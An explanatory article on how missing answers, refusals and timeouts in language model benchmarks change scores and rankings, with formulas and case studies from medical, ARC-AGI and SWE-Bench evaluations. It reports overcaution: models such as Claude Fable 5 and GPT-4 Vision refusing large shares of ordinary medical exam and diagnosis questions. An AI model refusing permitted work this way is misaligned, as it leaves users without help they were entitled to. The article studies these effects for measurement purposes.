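# Answer rates and abstentions in language model benchmarks, and comparisons restricted to cases every model answered

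## Cases, non-answers and three ways to compute a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, or cases, that researchers use to compare several language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A case might be an exam question, a patient record that calls for a diagnosis, or a software bug to fix. Each case comes with a way to mark the reply, such as an answer key, an automated test, or a human or machine grader with a reference answer. The headline result is nearly always an average over cases, and readers treat the averages as a ranking.

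Comparing averages in this way assumes that every model answered every case, which is often false. A model may return nothing for a record that is too long for it, run out of time, or decline to answer. The evaluator must then decide how to handle the missing results, and that decision can change which model comes first.

### From a query to a cell in the score table

Evaluators usually use a script to send each case to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another over a network. The request contains the prompt and a few settings, such as a maximum reply length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The reply arrives as a structured record, with the model's text in one field and bookkeeping in the others. For example, Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, put questions about preferences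 to eight models and saved the finish reason (a code for why the text stopped), the token counts, the delay and the cost with every response. Another script then looks for the answer in the text, grades it or passes it to a grader, and writes the mark into a table with one row per model and one column per case.

A cell can end up empty at any of these steps. The server may return an error code, the text field may be blank, or the script may find no recognisable answer in the text. Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026), in *The LALA Benchmark*, put 236 expert-written questions on language and literature to 17 models and got 41 blanks among 4,012 replies. Claude Fable 5 returned no text for six questions, after three attempts at each. Gemma 4 26B sent two empty replies, and four more of its requests failed because the record had no answer field. The logs record what was missing, but not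 enough to fully explain why.

*ReactionBench* (2026), a benchmark on modelling people's reactions to video, had even less information about its missing scores. Under one scoring protocol, the model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has no complete set of scores for 24 of 250 videos. The call log shows that the model was queried for each of them, but it doesn't include the raw replies needed to tell a parsing failure from an interrupted run.

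A *non-answer* is a case for which a model returned nothing that can be scored, whatever the reason. A wrong answer is not a non-answer, because it is scored, usually as zero. An *abstention* is a non-answer in which the model declined to answer or said that it did not know. In Hung's counts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a valid answer on every scored call, Claude Opus 4.8 on 63.3% of them, and Hermes 3, a variant of Meta's Llama, on only 37.1%. Claude refused 18.4% of the calls outright, and another 14.7% of its replies were malformed. Hermes refused just 1.3%, but its output was malformed on 54.3% of calls, and about a third of its replies reached the token cap. Abstention therefore explains a good part of Claude's non-answers and almost none of Hermes's.

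### Three scores from one table

Take a benchmark of $N$ cases. For model $m$ and case $i$, let $r_{mi}$ be 1 if the model returned a scorable answer and 0 if it did not, and let $s_{mi}$ be the mark, from 0 for wrong to 1 for right. The *answer rate* is the share of cases with a scorable answer:

$$\text{answer rate}_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{mi}$$

The *answered-only score* is the model's average over the cases it answered itself:

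$$\text{answered-only}_m = \frac{\sum_i r_{mi}\,s_{mi}}{\sum_i r_{mi}}$$

The *all-cases score* has the same numerator, but divides by the full number of cases, so that every non-answer counts as wrong:

$$\text{all-cases}_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_{mi}\,s_{mi}$$

For the *common-subset score*, the evaluator first finds the set $C$ of cases that every compared model answered, and then averages over those alone:

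$$\text{common-subset}_m = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} s_{mi}$$

If the lowest mark is zero, the all-cases score equals the answer rate times the answered-only score, so a reader with any two of these figures can calculate the third. To calculate the common-subset score, the reader needs the table itself, because that score depends on which cases each model left unanswered.

Here is an invented table of ten cases and two models, where 1 is right, 0 is wrong and a dash is a non-answer.

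| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Model B | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Model A answered seven cases and got six right. Model B answered nine and got seven right. Both answered cases 2 to 7, which make up the common subset, and each got five of those six right.

| | Answer rate | Answered-only | All-cases | Common-subset |
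|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 6/7 = 86% | 6/10 = 60% | 5/6 = 83% |
| Model B | 90% | 7/9 = 78% | 7/10 = 70% | 5/6 = 83% |
| Ahead | B | A | B | tie |

A leads on one score, B leads on another, and they tie on the third, though all three are calculated correctly. The all-cases score is the share of all submitted cases that a model answers correctly. It suits a hospital that plans to feed every incoming record to one model and has no use for a blank. The answered-only score is the share of a model's answers that are correct. It matters more to someone who has a fallback for blanks, such as a doctor who reads whatever the model skips. The common-subset score suits someone who wants to know which model does better on the cases both answered.

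The answered-only column also shows what statisticians call confounding. A leads by eight points there, although the two models did equally well on the cases they both answered, so the lead comes entirely from coverage. A's average includes case 1, which A got right, and leaves out cases 8 to 10, where B got two out of three. Each average depends on both the model's ability and the cases it answered, and the scores of 86 and 78 alone don't show how much of the gap comes from each. A hospital can raise its survival rate in the same way by transferring its sickest patients elsewhere. Restricting the comparison to the common subset removes the difference in coverage, but it also ignores cases 1, 8, 9 and 10, where the models may well differ most.

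The same reversals occur in real results. Foster and colleagues ran a second test with up to ten rewordings of each of 222 questions, and scored missing outputs as zero in their main results. In those results, Ministral 3 14B Reasoning scored 19.3% and Ministral 3 14B Instruct scored 27.9%. But the Reasoning model failed to produce a readable answer to 757 of its 2,131 prompts. After the evaluators dropped those failures, 199 questions remained, and on these Reasoning scored 29.8% and Instruct 28.3%.

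It is safer to call the two models tied, because a lead of 1.5 points on 199 questions is small and the comparison is not exactly matched. Reasoning's scores cover only the rewordings it answered, while Instruct's cover all of them. The large gap in the main results comes mostly from missing answers. The failed records contained token identifiers and no readable text, which looks more like a technical fault than a lack of literary skill.

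The choice does not always change the ranking. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports results with non-answers counted as zero. GPT-4o fell from 17th place to 25th on one of the two tasks, but the order of the models did not change on the other.

Some evaluators compare models on shared cases. *ReactionBench* leaves missing scores blank and adds a table of averages over the items with scores for all seven of its models, to avoid what it calls "model-specific denominators". There are 249 such videos under one scoring protocol and 226 under the other, where Qwen's missing scores limit the shared set. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of the language models inside voice agents, compares each model with its neighbour in the ranking on the scenarios that both completed. A pair usually shares more cases than a group of seven would,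 because only two models' missing results can exclude a case.

### Three kinds of missing answer

How far an answered-only score can mislead depends on why the answers are missing. The standard vocabulary for this goes back to Donald Rubin, who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when an analyst may ignore the process that made values go missing. Statisticians have since settled on three kinds of process. For a benchmark, let $x_i$ be the recorded features of a case, such as its length, subject or number of images, and let $s_{mi}$ now be the mark that the answer received or would have received.

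Answers are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the case or the mark:

$$P(r_{mi}=0 \mid x_i, s_{mi}) = P(r_{mi}=0)$$

The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. The benchmark equivalent is a server that drops one call in fifty regardless of the prompt's content. The answered cases are then effectively a random sample of all cases, so the answered-only score is less precise but unbiased.

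Answers are *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends on the recorded features and, once those are known, not on the mark:

$$P(r_{mi}=0 \mid x_i, s_{mi}) = P(r_{mi}=0 \mid x_i)$$

A scale that fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one fits this description, as long as someone recorded the surface. So does a model that times out more often on long patient records, if among records of equal length it is just as likely to time out when it would have been right as when it would have been wrong. Enders (2022) warns in *Applied Missing Data Analysis* that the name is misleading, because it suggests something haphazard when the process is systematic. In the patient-record example, the answered-only score overrepresents short records, so it is too high if short records are easier. An evaluator can correct for that by comparing models within bands of equal record length, but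 only if every band contains some answers. If a model rejects every record above a certain length, the formula still holds, but the evaluator has no long-record answers to estimate from.

Answers are *missing not at random* if the chance that an answer is missing still depends on the mark it would have received, after the evaluator accounts for the recorded features. For example, a scale might fail more often under heavier objects. Similarly, a model might say "I don't know" mostly on questions it would have got wrong, even among questions that look identical in every recorded respect. Its answered-only score is then higher than the score it would have had if it had answered everything, and sorting the cases by length or subject will not reveal this.

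*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* states that simple fixes, such as a plain average over answered cases, mostly work only when values are missing completely at random, which is often unrealistic. Rubin's conditions depended on the type of inference. For likelihood and Bayesian methods, which fit a model to the available data, "missing at random" is enough if the parameters that govern which values are missing are distinct from those under study. For inferences about how an estimate would vary over repeated samples, he also required that the observed data be "observed at random".

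That second phrase has mostly dropped out of use. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) notes that the 1976 paper never mentions "missing completely at random", so it does not contain all of the familiar threefold scheme. It also finds that later authors use "missing at random" in two senses. Rubin's definition concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, while most later writers mean every pattern that could have occurred. For a benchmark, the two senses differ whenever a rerun would time out on different cases.

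*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) simulates all three kinds of gap in a table of models and benchmark items. It classifies answers lost to slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals as missing "completely at random" because it considers such failures external. That seems right for rate limits but hard to defend for refusals, since a model is far more likely to refuse a question about toxins than one about geometry. The paper also cites items that trigger safety mechanisms in its simulation of answers missing *not* at random. That simulation picks some items and deletes every wrong answer to them, which is an extreme version of a model abstaining when it would have been wrong.

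Hung errs in the other direction. Hung concludes that the lost answers in that study are "not missing at random" because they fell on three models and had two main causes. But the model and the prompt format are both recorded. If the gaps depend on them, the answers are not missing "completely at random", but they could still be missing "at random". Showing that they are "not missing at random" would require evidence that, for a given model and format, the missing replies would have differed from the ones that arrived.

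Such evidence is hard to get because the marks that would settle the question are missing from the table. Enders describes the assumptions behind all three kinds as mostly untestable. An evaluator can still investigate what caused each gap, and knowing the cause, such as a length limit or a dropped connection, helps considerably in judging which kind is plausible.

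## Why models return no answer, and which cases they miss

The causes of non-answers range from a provider's size limit to a full disk, and each one hits a different kind of case.

### Requests that exceed a limit

A provider's server returns an error without running the model if a request has too many images, too many megabytes, or more tokens than the model's context window (the amount of text and image data it can take in at once). The missing answer is not evidence about the model's ability, but it is more likely for cases with larger requests. In hospital data, the largest requests come from patients with CT and MRI scans. A cap of 100 images was the main reason Claude models gave a diagnosis for only about 65% of the patients in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026).

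Providers have raised these limits a lot since then. Anthropic accepted 100 images per API request in October 2025. A year later it accepts 600, though still only 100 for models with a 200,000-token context window, according to Anthropic's *Vision*. OpenAI accepted 500 images at the time of the hospital study and now accepts 1,500 images and 512 MB per request. Google allows 3,600 image files, according to *画像の理解*, the Japanese edition of its guide to image understanding. Loher (2026) announced in *Increased file size limits and expanded inputs support in Gemini API* that developers could send 100 MB of data inside a request, up from 20 MB, or link to stored files instead.

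Context windows have grown too. In November 2025, Anthropic's *What is the maximum prompt length?* listed 200,000 tokens as the standard for API users, with 1 million available only on Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Anthropic's *Models overview* now lists a 1-million-token window for all four current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can use up to 922,000.

A request can meet one limit and still exceed another. Newer Claude models use up to 4,784 tokens per image, so about 209 full-resolution images fill a million-token window, although the image cap allows 600. A CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels uses only 361 tokens, so 600 of those fit easily. Anthropic also applies a stricter pixel limit to every image once a request contains more than 20, so a very large scan that is accepted on its own can fail in a request with 21 images.

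Limits on image size and number also vary by service. For Claude models, Amazon Bedrock accepts images of up to 5 MB, half of what Anthropic's API accepts, and the claude.ai website accepts only 20 images per message. Two evaluators who test the same model on the same patients through different services could therefore be missing answers for different patients.

Higher caps will turn many of these blanks into answers, but not necessarily good ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that their models are unsuitable for interpreting CT scans. If the new answers are poor, a model's answered-only score will fall as its answer rate rises.

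### Replies that run out of tokens or time

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and both parts count towards the maximum reply length. The current top models from Anthropic and OpenAI can produce up to 128,000 tokens per reply, but evaluators often set a lower cap to save money. If a model reaches the cap before it finishes its working, the reply contains no answer. A time limit has the same effect, as ARC Prize found when OpenAI's o3 timed out on many of its visual puzzles. Harder problems usually take more working, so the missing answers are mainly on hard cases.

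Hung's study of AI preferences shows that missing scores can be concentrated in a few models. Hung tried to compute 3,000 scores from the replies of eight models, but 158 (5.3%) could not be computed. Five models lost no scores. Hermes lost 30.4% of its scores and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10.4%, which leaves about five lost scores for Llama. Hermes reached the token cap on 32.4% of its responses, while no other model did so on more than 0.8%. Each score combines several replies, so Hermes kept about 70% of its scores even though well over half of its replies were invalid.

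Only 5.3% of the scores were missing, but Hung's statistical method requires a score in every cell of the table. The main analysis therefore dropped three of the eight models (Hermes, Claude and Llama), which left 62.5% of the table.

Hung proposes a higher token cap, but it's not obvious that this would work. In a pilot, Hung read some of the truncated replies and found that they had gone off task instead of stopping just short of an answer. Hung therefore decided before the main run not to recover answers from the first line of truncated replies. Recovering them in a separate check still left the same three models out and barely changed the main result.

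Other settings can matter as much as the cap. Gemini 3.1 Pro returned an error on every call with reasoning switched off, so an evaluator who turned it off to save tokens would have gotten no answers from the model. Hermes exceeded the cap on four of seven trial calls with reasoning off, and on none with reasoning on.

### Filters and refusals

*Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics* (Kaczmarczyk, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2024) provides an early and much clearer example of selective refusal. The study tested nine models on 945 cases from the NEJM Image Challenge, a weekly online quiz in which readers of the *New England Journal of Medicine* look at a medical image and choose from five answers. GPT-4 Vision answered only 718 cases (76%) and declined others with replies such as an apology that it could not interpret medical images. Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision gave no answer to one case,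 returning the code "block_reason: OTHER", which gives no specific reason. The other seven models answered every case.

The team then compared the difficulty, image size and question length of the cases GPT-4 Vision answered and those it didn't. For each feature, they used a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the cases and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The answered cases were easier for human participants, who had got 50.0% of them right on average, against 47.6% of the unanswered ones (p = 0.033). The answered cases also had smaller images and longer question texts (p < 0.001 for both).

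Participants averaged 49.4% on the full quiz and only 0.6 points more on the cases that GPT-4 Vision answered, so those cases were slightly easier. This difference would barely inflate the model's answered-only score, unless the cases that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people. The separate tests also can't show which feature mattered, because cases with long descriptions may also tend to have small images.

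When comparing models, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues counted unanswered cases as wrong. GPT-4 Vision answered 718 of the 945 cases, so it was marked wrong on the other 227. All three Claude 3 models beat it, and the best of them got 565 cases right (59.8%). To match that, GPT-4 Vision would have needed to get 79% of its answers right. The researchers suggest that Claude's lead may reflect better aligned training at Anthropic, but GPT-4 Vision's unanswered cases could account for much of the gap.

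Current models differ enormously in how often they refuse medical images. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested four models on eight biomedical benchmarks. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused at most 0.4% of questions on the text benchmarks, and similarly few on most of the image benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 was very different:

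| Benchmark | Material | Cases | Refusals by Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Symptom lists for rare diseases | 1,122 | 1,115 (99.4%) |
| PathVQA | Tissue images | 171 | 71 (41.5%) |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 1,000 | 200 (20.0%) |
| MedQA | Medical licensing questions | 1,273 | 222 (17.4%) |
| MedXpertQA Text | Specialist exam questions | 2,450 | 305 (12.4%) |
| MedXpertQA MM | Specialist questions with images | 400 | 32 (8.0%) |

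These six rows add up to 1,945, the total number of refusals the team logged, so none were on the other two benchmarks, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, which both consist of radiology images. Fable 5 refused about one in ten of the 1,000 image questions, and more than two-thirds of those refusals were on tissue images.

Fable 5's refusals cluster by subject. On MedQA, 92.3% of the questions it refused came from Step 1, the part of the US licensing exam that covers basic science, compared with 45.1% of the questions it answered. Difficulty explains little of this. The other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. Fable 5 skipped many easy questions, unlike GPT-4 Vision, which skipped slightly harder cases.

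Most of these refusals seem to have come from safety classifiers rather than from the model itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes these classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and can decline them. Of the 305 refusals on MedXpertQA Text, 266 contained no text, which suggests that a classifier stopped the request before the model wrote anything. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning. Counting all 305 as abstentions would attribute decisions to the model that a classifier probably made. Fable 5.2 has since replaced Fable 5 as Anthropic's top model, so the rates may have changed.

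The same safeguard can also send a question to a different model. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (2026), Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues typed 500 health questions into the Claude website during Fable 5's first days in June 2026. The website sent 243 of them (48.6%) to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and cut off another 21 partway through an answer. An evaluator who overlooked the on-screen notice would have credited Opus's answers to Fable 5. By contrast, in the API tests by Okonkwo and colleagues, the record listed Fable 5 as the model for every refusal and showed no sign of a substitute.

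Topic again made a large difference. The website rerouted 88.9% of the cancer questions but only 26.3% of the mental health questions. Wording could matter too. The website rerouted "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" to Opus, while Fable 5 fully answered the same question about high blood pressure.

Adiniaev and colleagues also put the 500 questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 95. The website had rerouted only 25 of those, so at most 187 of the 500 questions (37%) got a full answer from both Fable 5 and Gemini. The common subset shrinks quickly when models refuse different questions, even with only two models.

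Smaller tests show similar differences between products. In May 2025, *An Exploratory Study* gave 16 urological images to four public chatbots. Gemini declined all 16, Copilot declined four, and ChatGPT and Grok declined none. In *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, Qwen returned only a "Content security warning" for two image questions.

### Replies that the script cannot read

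Sometimes a model replies, but the scoring script can't find an answer in the text. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) asked twelve models for yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use, and limited API replies to 100 tokens. The script couldn't parse 7.09% of the responses. Most came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which produced malformed text or long conditional answers. A model that begins with "it depends" may reach the 100-token limit before it gives a verdict.

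The script that reads models' answers can miss some kinds of answer more often than others. Temkit measured how far a run of earlier verdicts sways the next one, using a script that at first recognised "no" more readily than "yes". This made the models look more negative than they were and hid part of the effect. Correcting the script raised the measured effect by about a fifth, from 0.14 to 0.17 on a standardised scale. The lost answers were missing not at random, because the loss depended on the answer itself.

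It can also be unclear whether an unreadable reply is a non-answer. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 models questions whose answers vary by country, such as the legal drinking age, to see how often the models defaulted to the American answer. In 18.2% of the responses from the instruction-tuned models, the automated judge found neither a valid local answer nor the American one. Some of those responses may have been evasive, but confident wrong answers would be counted in the same group. Leaving the group out kept the models in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means an identical order, though several models could still have changed places.

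Refusal counts don't include every case that lacks a score. GPT-5 refused no cases on RareBench, but Okonkwo and colleagues have scores for only 1,079 of the benchmark's 1,122 cases.

### Outages and retries

Answers lost to outages are the closest to randomly missing, though they can be spread just as unevenly between models as other missing answers. Daily API quotas limited Temkit to 1,470 calls on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 990 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 8,190 for most of the other models. If a script runs a benchmark's cases in order, a quota that runs out always removes the last ones. Hung avoided this by running every combination of model, prompt format and topic once before repeating any of them, so stopping early would have removed whole repeats rather than particular cases.

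Most evaluators retry failed calls, and their retry rules affect the answer rate. If each attempt fails independently with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $p^k$. With a 10% failure rate, three attempts leave only one call in a thousand unanswered. But a request with too many images fails every time. So if a case keeps failing while others succeed, the cause is probably the case itself rather than chance.

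Retrying a refusal is more questionable than retrying a dropped connection, particularly if the evaluator changes the prompt. Okonkwo and colleagues resent Fable 5 all 1,115 RareBench cases it had refused, without the original instruction to act as a clinical decision support system. It answered 104 of them (9.3%), and its first diagnosis was right in 39.4% of those. The other models' first diagnoses were right in 20.9% to 27.7% of cases, but with the original prompt and over the whole benchmark. The team sensibly kept the 104 answers out of the main results, because the cases that got past the filter were not a fair sample.

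Fable 5 still refused 99.7% of the cases from one source, which were largely severe metabolic disorders in children, but only 48.8% of those from another. The cases it answered from that second source were nearly all autoimmune diseases in adults. The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but they match the underlying counts only for the second attempt.

An evaluator also has to decide which attempt to count, and the choice can change the finding. Temkit's run of Qwen3 30B crashed when the disk filled up, and a fault in the restart produced 2,186 duplicate results. Qwen showed no significant effect when Temkit kept the first copy of each, but it showed a significant tendency to go against its earlier verdicts when Temkit kept the last copy or a random one.

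### Gaps that can close without a new model

The cause of a missing answer matters because some missing answers reflect the model's ability and others don't. When Anthropic made the million-token context window generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, it also raised their limit from 100 to 600 images or PDF pages (*1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*). An evaluator who had counted oversized cases as wrong could have rerun the benchmark and seen both models' scores rise, though neither model had changed.

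Filters can also stop a model from returning an answer. Anthropic offers a limited group of customers Claude Mythos 5, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5 but lacks its classifiers. Fable 5's refusals are therefore poor evidence about what the underlying model knows. They still matter to a clinic that can only buy Fable 5, because it gets no answer whether the model lacks the knowledge or a classifier blocks the response.

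A timeout on a hard problem is much closer to a wrong answer. The model received the question but didn't finish within the time limit. More time might help, but a model that needs it is less capable within that limit than one that doesn't. The unfinished answers would probably also have been wrong more often than the finished ones.

When a token cap cuts off a response, the missing answer may be due to the cap or to the model. An evaluator can find out which by rerunning only the truncated cases with a higher cap. If Hermes then gave valid answers, Hung's cap was too low, but if its output was still off task, the problem would be the model.

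## How missing answers raise or lower a score

The reason answers are missing suggests whether their absence raises or lowers a score. The size of the effect depends on how many answers are missing and how well the model would have done on those cases.

### The size of the error

Let $r$ be a model's answer rate and $A$ its answered-only score. Let $U$ be the average mark it would have got on the cases it did not answer. If it had answered every case, its score $F$ would have been the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

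$$F = rA + (1-r)U$$

Subtracting this from the answered-only score gives the error:

$$A - F = (1-r)A - (1-r)U = (1-r)(A-U)$$

If a model answers 80% of the cases and gets 70% of those right, but would have got only 40% of the others right, its answered-only score is 0.2 × (70 − 40) = 6 points too high. If it would have done better on the missing cases than on the ones it answered, the answered-only score is too low.

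People had answered every case in the medical image quiz that Kaczmarczyk and colleagues used, so their scores can be used to check the formula. They scored 2.4 points lower on the 24% of cases that GPT-4 Vision left unanswered than on the cases it answered. Their score on the answered cases should therefore be 0.24 × 2.4 ≈ 0.6 points higher than their score on the full quiz, which matches the actual difference. The model's own $U$ is unknown.

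The all-cases score sets $U$ to zero and so equals $rA$. This is too low by $(1-r)U$ and can never be too high. It is also lower than $A$ by $(1-r)A$, so the same share of missing answers takes more points from a strong model than from a weak one. If 10% of answers are missing, a model that is right on 80% of its answers loses 8 points, and one that is right on 30% loses 3.

If a model would have done no better on the missing cases than on the others, its true score $F$ lies between its all-cases and answered-only scores. Where it lies between them depends on the ratio of $U$ to $A$. For example, if the model would have done half as well on the missing cases as on the others, $F$ is midway between the two scores.

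A larger benchmark doesn't correct the bias from missing answers. Ten times as many cases would reduce the random error, but if the model kept skipping the same kind of case, the estimate would converge on the wrong value.

The score a model "would have" received can be ambiguous. For a dropped connection, it is fairly clearly the mark for the lost reply. For a timeout, it depends on the conditions the evaluator imagines. The model would again return nothing within the same time limit, might solve the problem with an extra hour, and might guess if it had to answer immediately. Each assumption gives a different $U$, and so a different "true" score.

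### When two models' errors cancel

Most readers care less about a model's score than about its lead over another model. For models 1 and 2, the answered-only lead differs from the lead on all cases by the difference between their two errors:

$$(A_1 - A_2) - (F_1 - F_2) = (1-r_1)(A_1-U_1) - (1-r_2)(A_2-U_2)$$

The errors cancel when the two products on the right are equal, which can happen even if the models' answer rates differ. A model that skips 10% of cases and would have scored 40 points lower on them than on the cases it answered has an error of 4 points. So does a model that skips 40% and would have scored 10 points lower on them. Equal answer rates don't guarantee that the errors cancel, because the score gaps can still differ.

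Scoring only the answered cases can distort the gap between two models even if both skip exactly the same cases. Suppose both skip the hardest fifth of a benchmark. The stronger model scores 90% on the rest and would have scored 50% on the hard cases, while the weaker one scores 40% and would have scored 20%. Their answered-only scores are too high by 8 and 4 points, so the measured lead is 50 points instead of 46.

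When two models' all-cases scores are compared, the errors cancel if both models lost the same number of answers that would have been right. In the invented ten-case table from the start, if Model A would have got one of its three missing cases right and Model B would have got its single missing case right, their true scores are 70% and 80%.

The answered-only scores of 86% and 78% put A ahead by 8 points, when it should be 10 points behind. A's score is 16 points too high and B's is 2 points too low. The all-cases scores of 60% and 70% are both 10 points too low, but they give B the correct lead. That lead would be wrong under different guesses about the missing answers.

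### Scores that came out too high: o3 and o4-mini on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs the benchmark and keeps some puzzles off the public internet for testing commercial models. For *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the foundation tested these two OpenAI reasoning models, which were then new, on 740 tasks from the first and second versions of the benchmark. It ran each model at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

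These results are for the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the easier version of the benchmark. At the high setting, the models timed out or did not respond in most cases. The all-cases scores for the two high runs and the answered-only score for the medium run can be calculated from the published figures.

| Run | Tasks returned | Answered-only | All-cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 93 of 100 | 57% | 53% |
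| o3, high effort | 37 of 100 | 82% | 30% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 29 of 100 | 89% | 26% |

o3's answered-only score is 25 points higher at high reasoning effort than at medium, but its all-cases score is 23 points lower, below the 41% it scored at low effort. Neither difference measures the effect of extra reasoning, because the answered-only comparison leaves out nearly two-thirds of the tasks and the all-cases comparison mostly reflects timeouts.

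By the formula, if o3-high would have solved 36% of the 63 tasks it never returned, its true score would be 53%, the same as o3-medium's, and its answered-only score would be 29 points too high. To match o4-mini at medium effort (42%), o4-mini-high would have needed to solve only 23% of its missing tasks, and its answered-only score would then be 47 points too high.

An answered-only score of 82% was also easy to believe for anyone who expected the released o3 to match the early version that OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024. That version scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per task and 88% with more computing power, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). But OpenAI had told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model with less computing power available.

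ARC Prize had two reasons to think that the returned tasks were easier than the missing ones. Answers returned early were more accurate than those returned late, and wrong answers tended to use more tokens. If accuracy falls the longer a model works, it would probably have been even lower on the tasks still unfinished at the cut-off. This is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one.

The other sign is that models running with less computing power tended to solve a smaller share of the missing tasks than of the tasks that o3-high returned. This is closer to direct evidence about $U$, since it concerns the missing tasks themselves, but it comes from different models. High effort might help most on the tasks that o3 fails at low effort.

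The evaluators also compared o3-medium and o3-high on the same tasks and found that high effort used more tokens to reach the same answers. On easy tasks, it often brought no gain in accuracy. That fits the idea that most of the jump to 82% came from which tasks were returned. The post doesn't give o3-medium's accuracy on the 37 tasks that o3-high returned, which would come closest to settling the question.

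The comparison between the two high runs is just as doubtful. o4-mini-high scores 7 points higher than o3-high, although o3 led by 20 points at low effort and 11 at medium. o4-mini returned answers for fewer tasks, and those tasks may have been easier. Chance could also explain the lead, because a 7-point gap in samples this small is two or three tasks.

On ARC-AGI-2, the harder version, the percentages are based on so few tasks that they are nearly meaningless. o4-mini-high returned answers to 11 of 120 tasks and solved two, for a score of 18%, about eight times the 2.3% it got at medium effort. Counting the other 109 tasks as wrong lowers its score to 1.7%, slightly below its medium-effort score. o3-high returned answers to 15 tasks and scored 6%, or about one solved task.

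ARC Prize kept all the high-effort runs off its leaderboard. It published the partial figures for transparency but warned that they were unrepresentative and "at best" an upper bound on performance. They are an upper bound only if the models would have done no better on the missing tasks than on the returned ones. The evidence above makes that likely but doesn't prove it.

This seems like the right decision. o3-medium's seven missing tasks were instead counted as wrong, and its score of 53% was kept. That is also reasonable, since seven missing tasks can lower a score by at most seven points. But the post doesn't set a minimum answer rate, and a run that returned 70 tasks would have been harder to decide on.

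ARC Prize's current testing policy still sets no numerical threshold. It allows ARC Prize to leave out a reasoning level that timeouts make impossible to complete reliably, provided it discloses the omission and explains why. ARC Prize still marks tasks as incorrect when a model did not produce a full set of outputs, according to the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Results labeled "preview" may be based on incomplete testing.

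### Scores that came out too low: GPT-5 on SWE-Bench Pro

Counting missing answers as wrong can hide how good the finished answers are. The clearest example comes from coding agents, language models that work on a task over many steps by running commands on a computer. A program called a harness passes the model's commands to the computer and sends back the output.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 tasks from real software projects, 731 of them public. The agent gets a code base and a description of a bug or missing feature, and must submit a patch, a set of changes to the code. The task counts as resolved if the patch passes the new tests without breaking the old ones. If a run ends without a submission, the official score counts this non-answer as a failure.

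The software company nilenso went through the logs of four models on 730 of the public tasks. Its *Reference Tables* give each model's number of submissions and resolved tasks, and the scores below are calculated from those counts.

| Model | Submitted | Resolved | Answer rate | Answered-only | All-cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 718 | 319 | 98.4% | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5 | 623 | 265 | 85.3% | 42.5% | 36.3% |
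| GLM 4.5 | 713 | 259 | 97.7% | 36.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 690 | 142 | 94.5% | 20.6% | 19.5% |

Sonnet leads GPT-5 by 7.4 points over all tasks, but by 1.9 points when each model is scored only on the tasks it submitted. The ranking is the same either way, but GPT-5 goes from a near tie with GLM to a 6-point lead over it.

Missing submissions lowered GPT-5's score by 6.2 points and Sonnet's by 0.7, so Sonnet's lead is 5.5 points larger when they count as failures than when they are excluded. GPT-5 would have needed to resolve 54 of its 107 missing tasks to match Sonnet, a higher rate than it achieved on the tasks it submitted.

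The 1.9-point gap in answered-only scores may not be the real gap, for the same reason as on ARC-AGI: the 107 tasks with no submission may be harder than the rest. A model also gets a higher answered-only score by submitting nothing than by submitting a patch that fails. If GPT-5 had submitted an empty patch for each of the 107 tasks, it would have resolved the same tasks, but its answered-only score would have dropped from 42.5% to 36.3%. Sonnet submitted 399 patches that did not work, and all of them lower its score.

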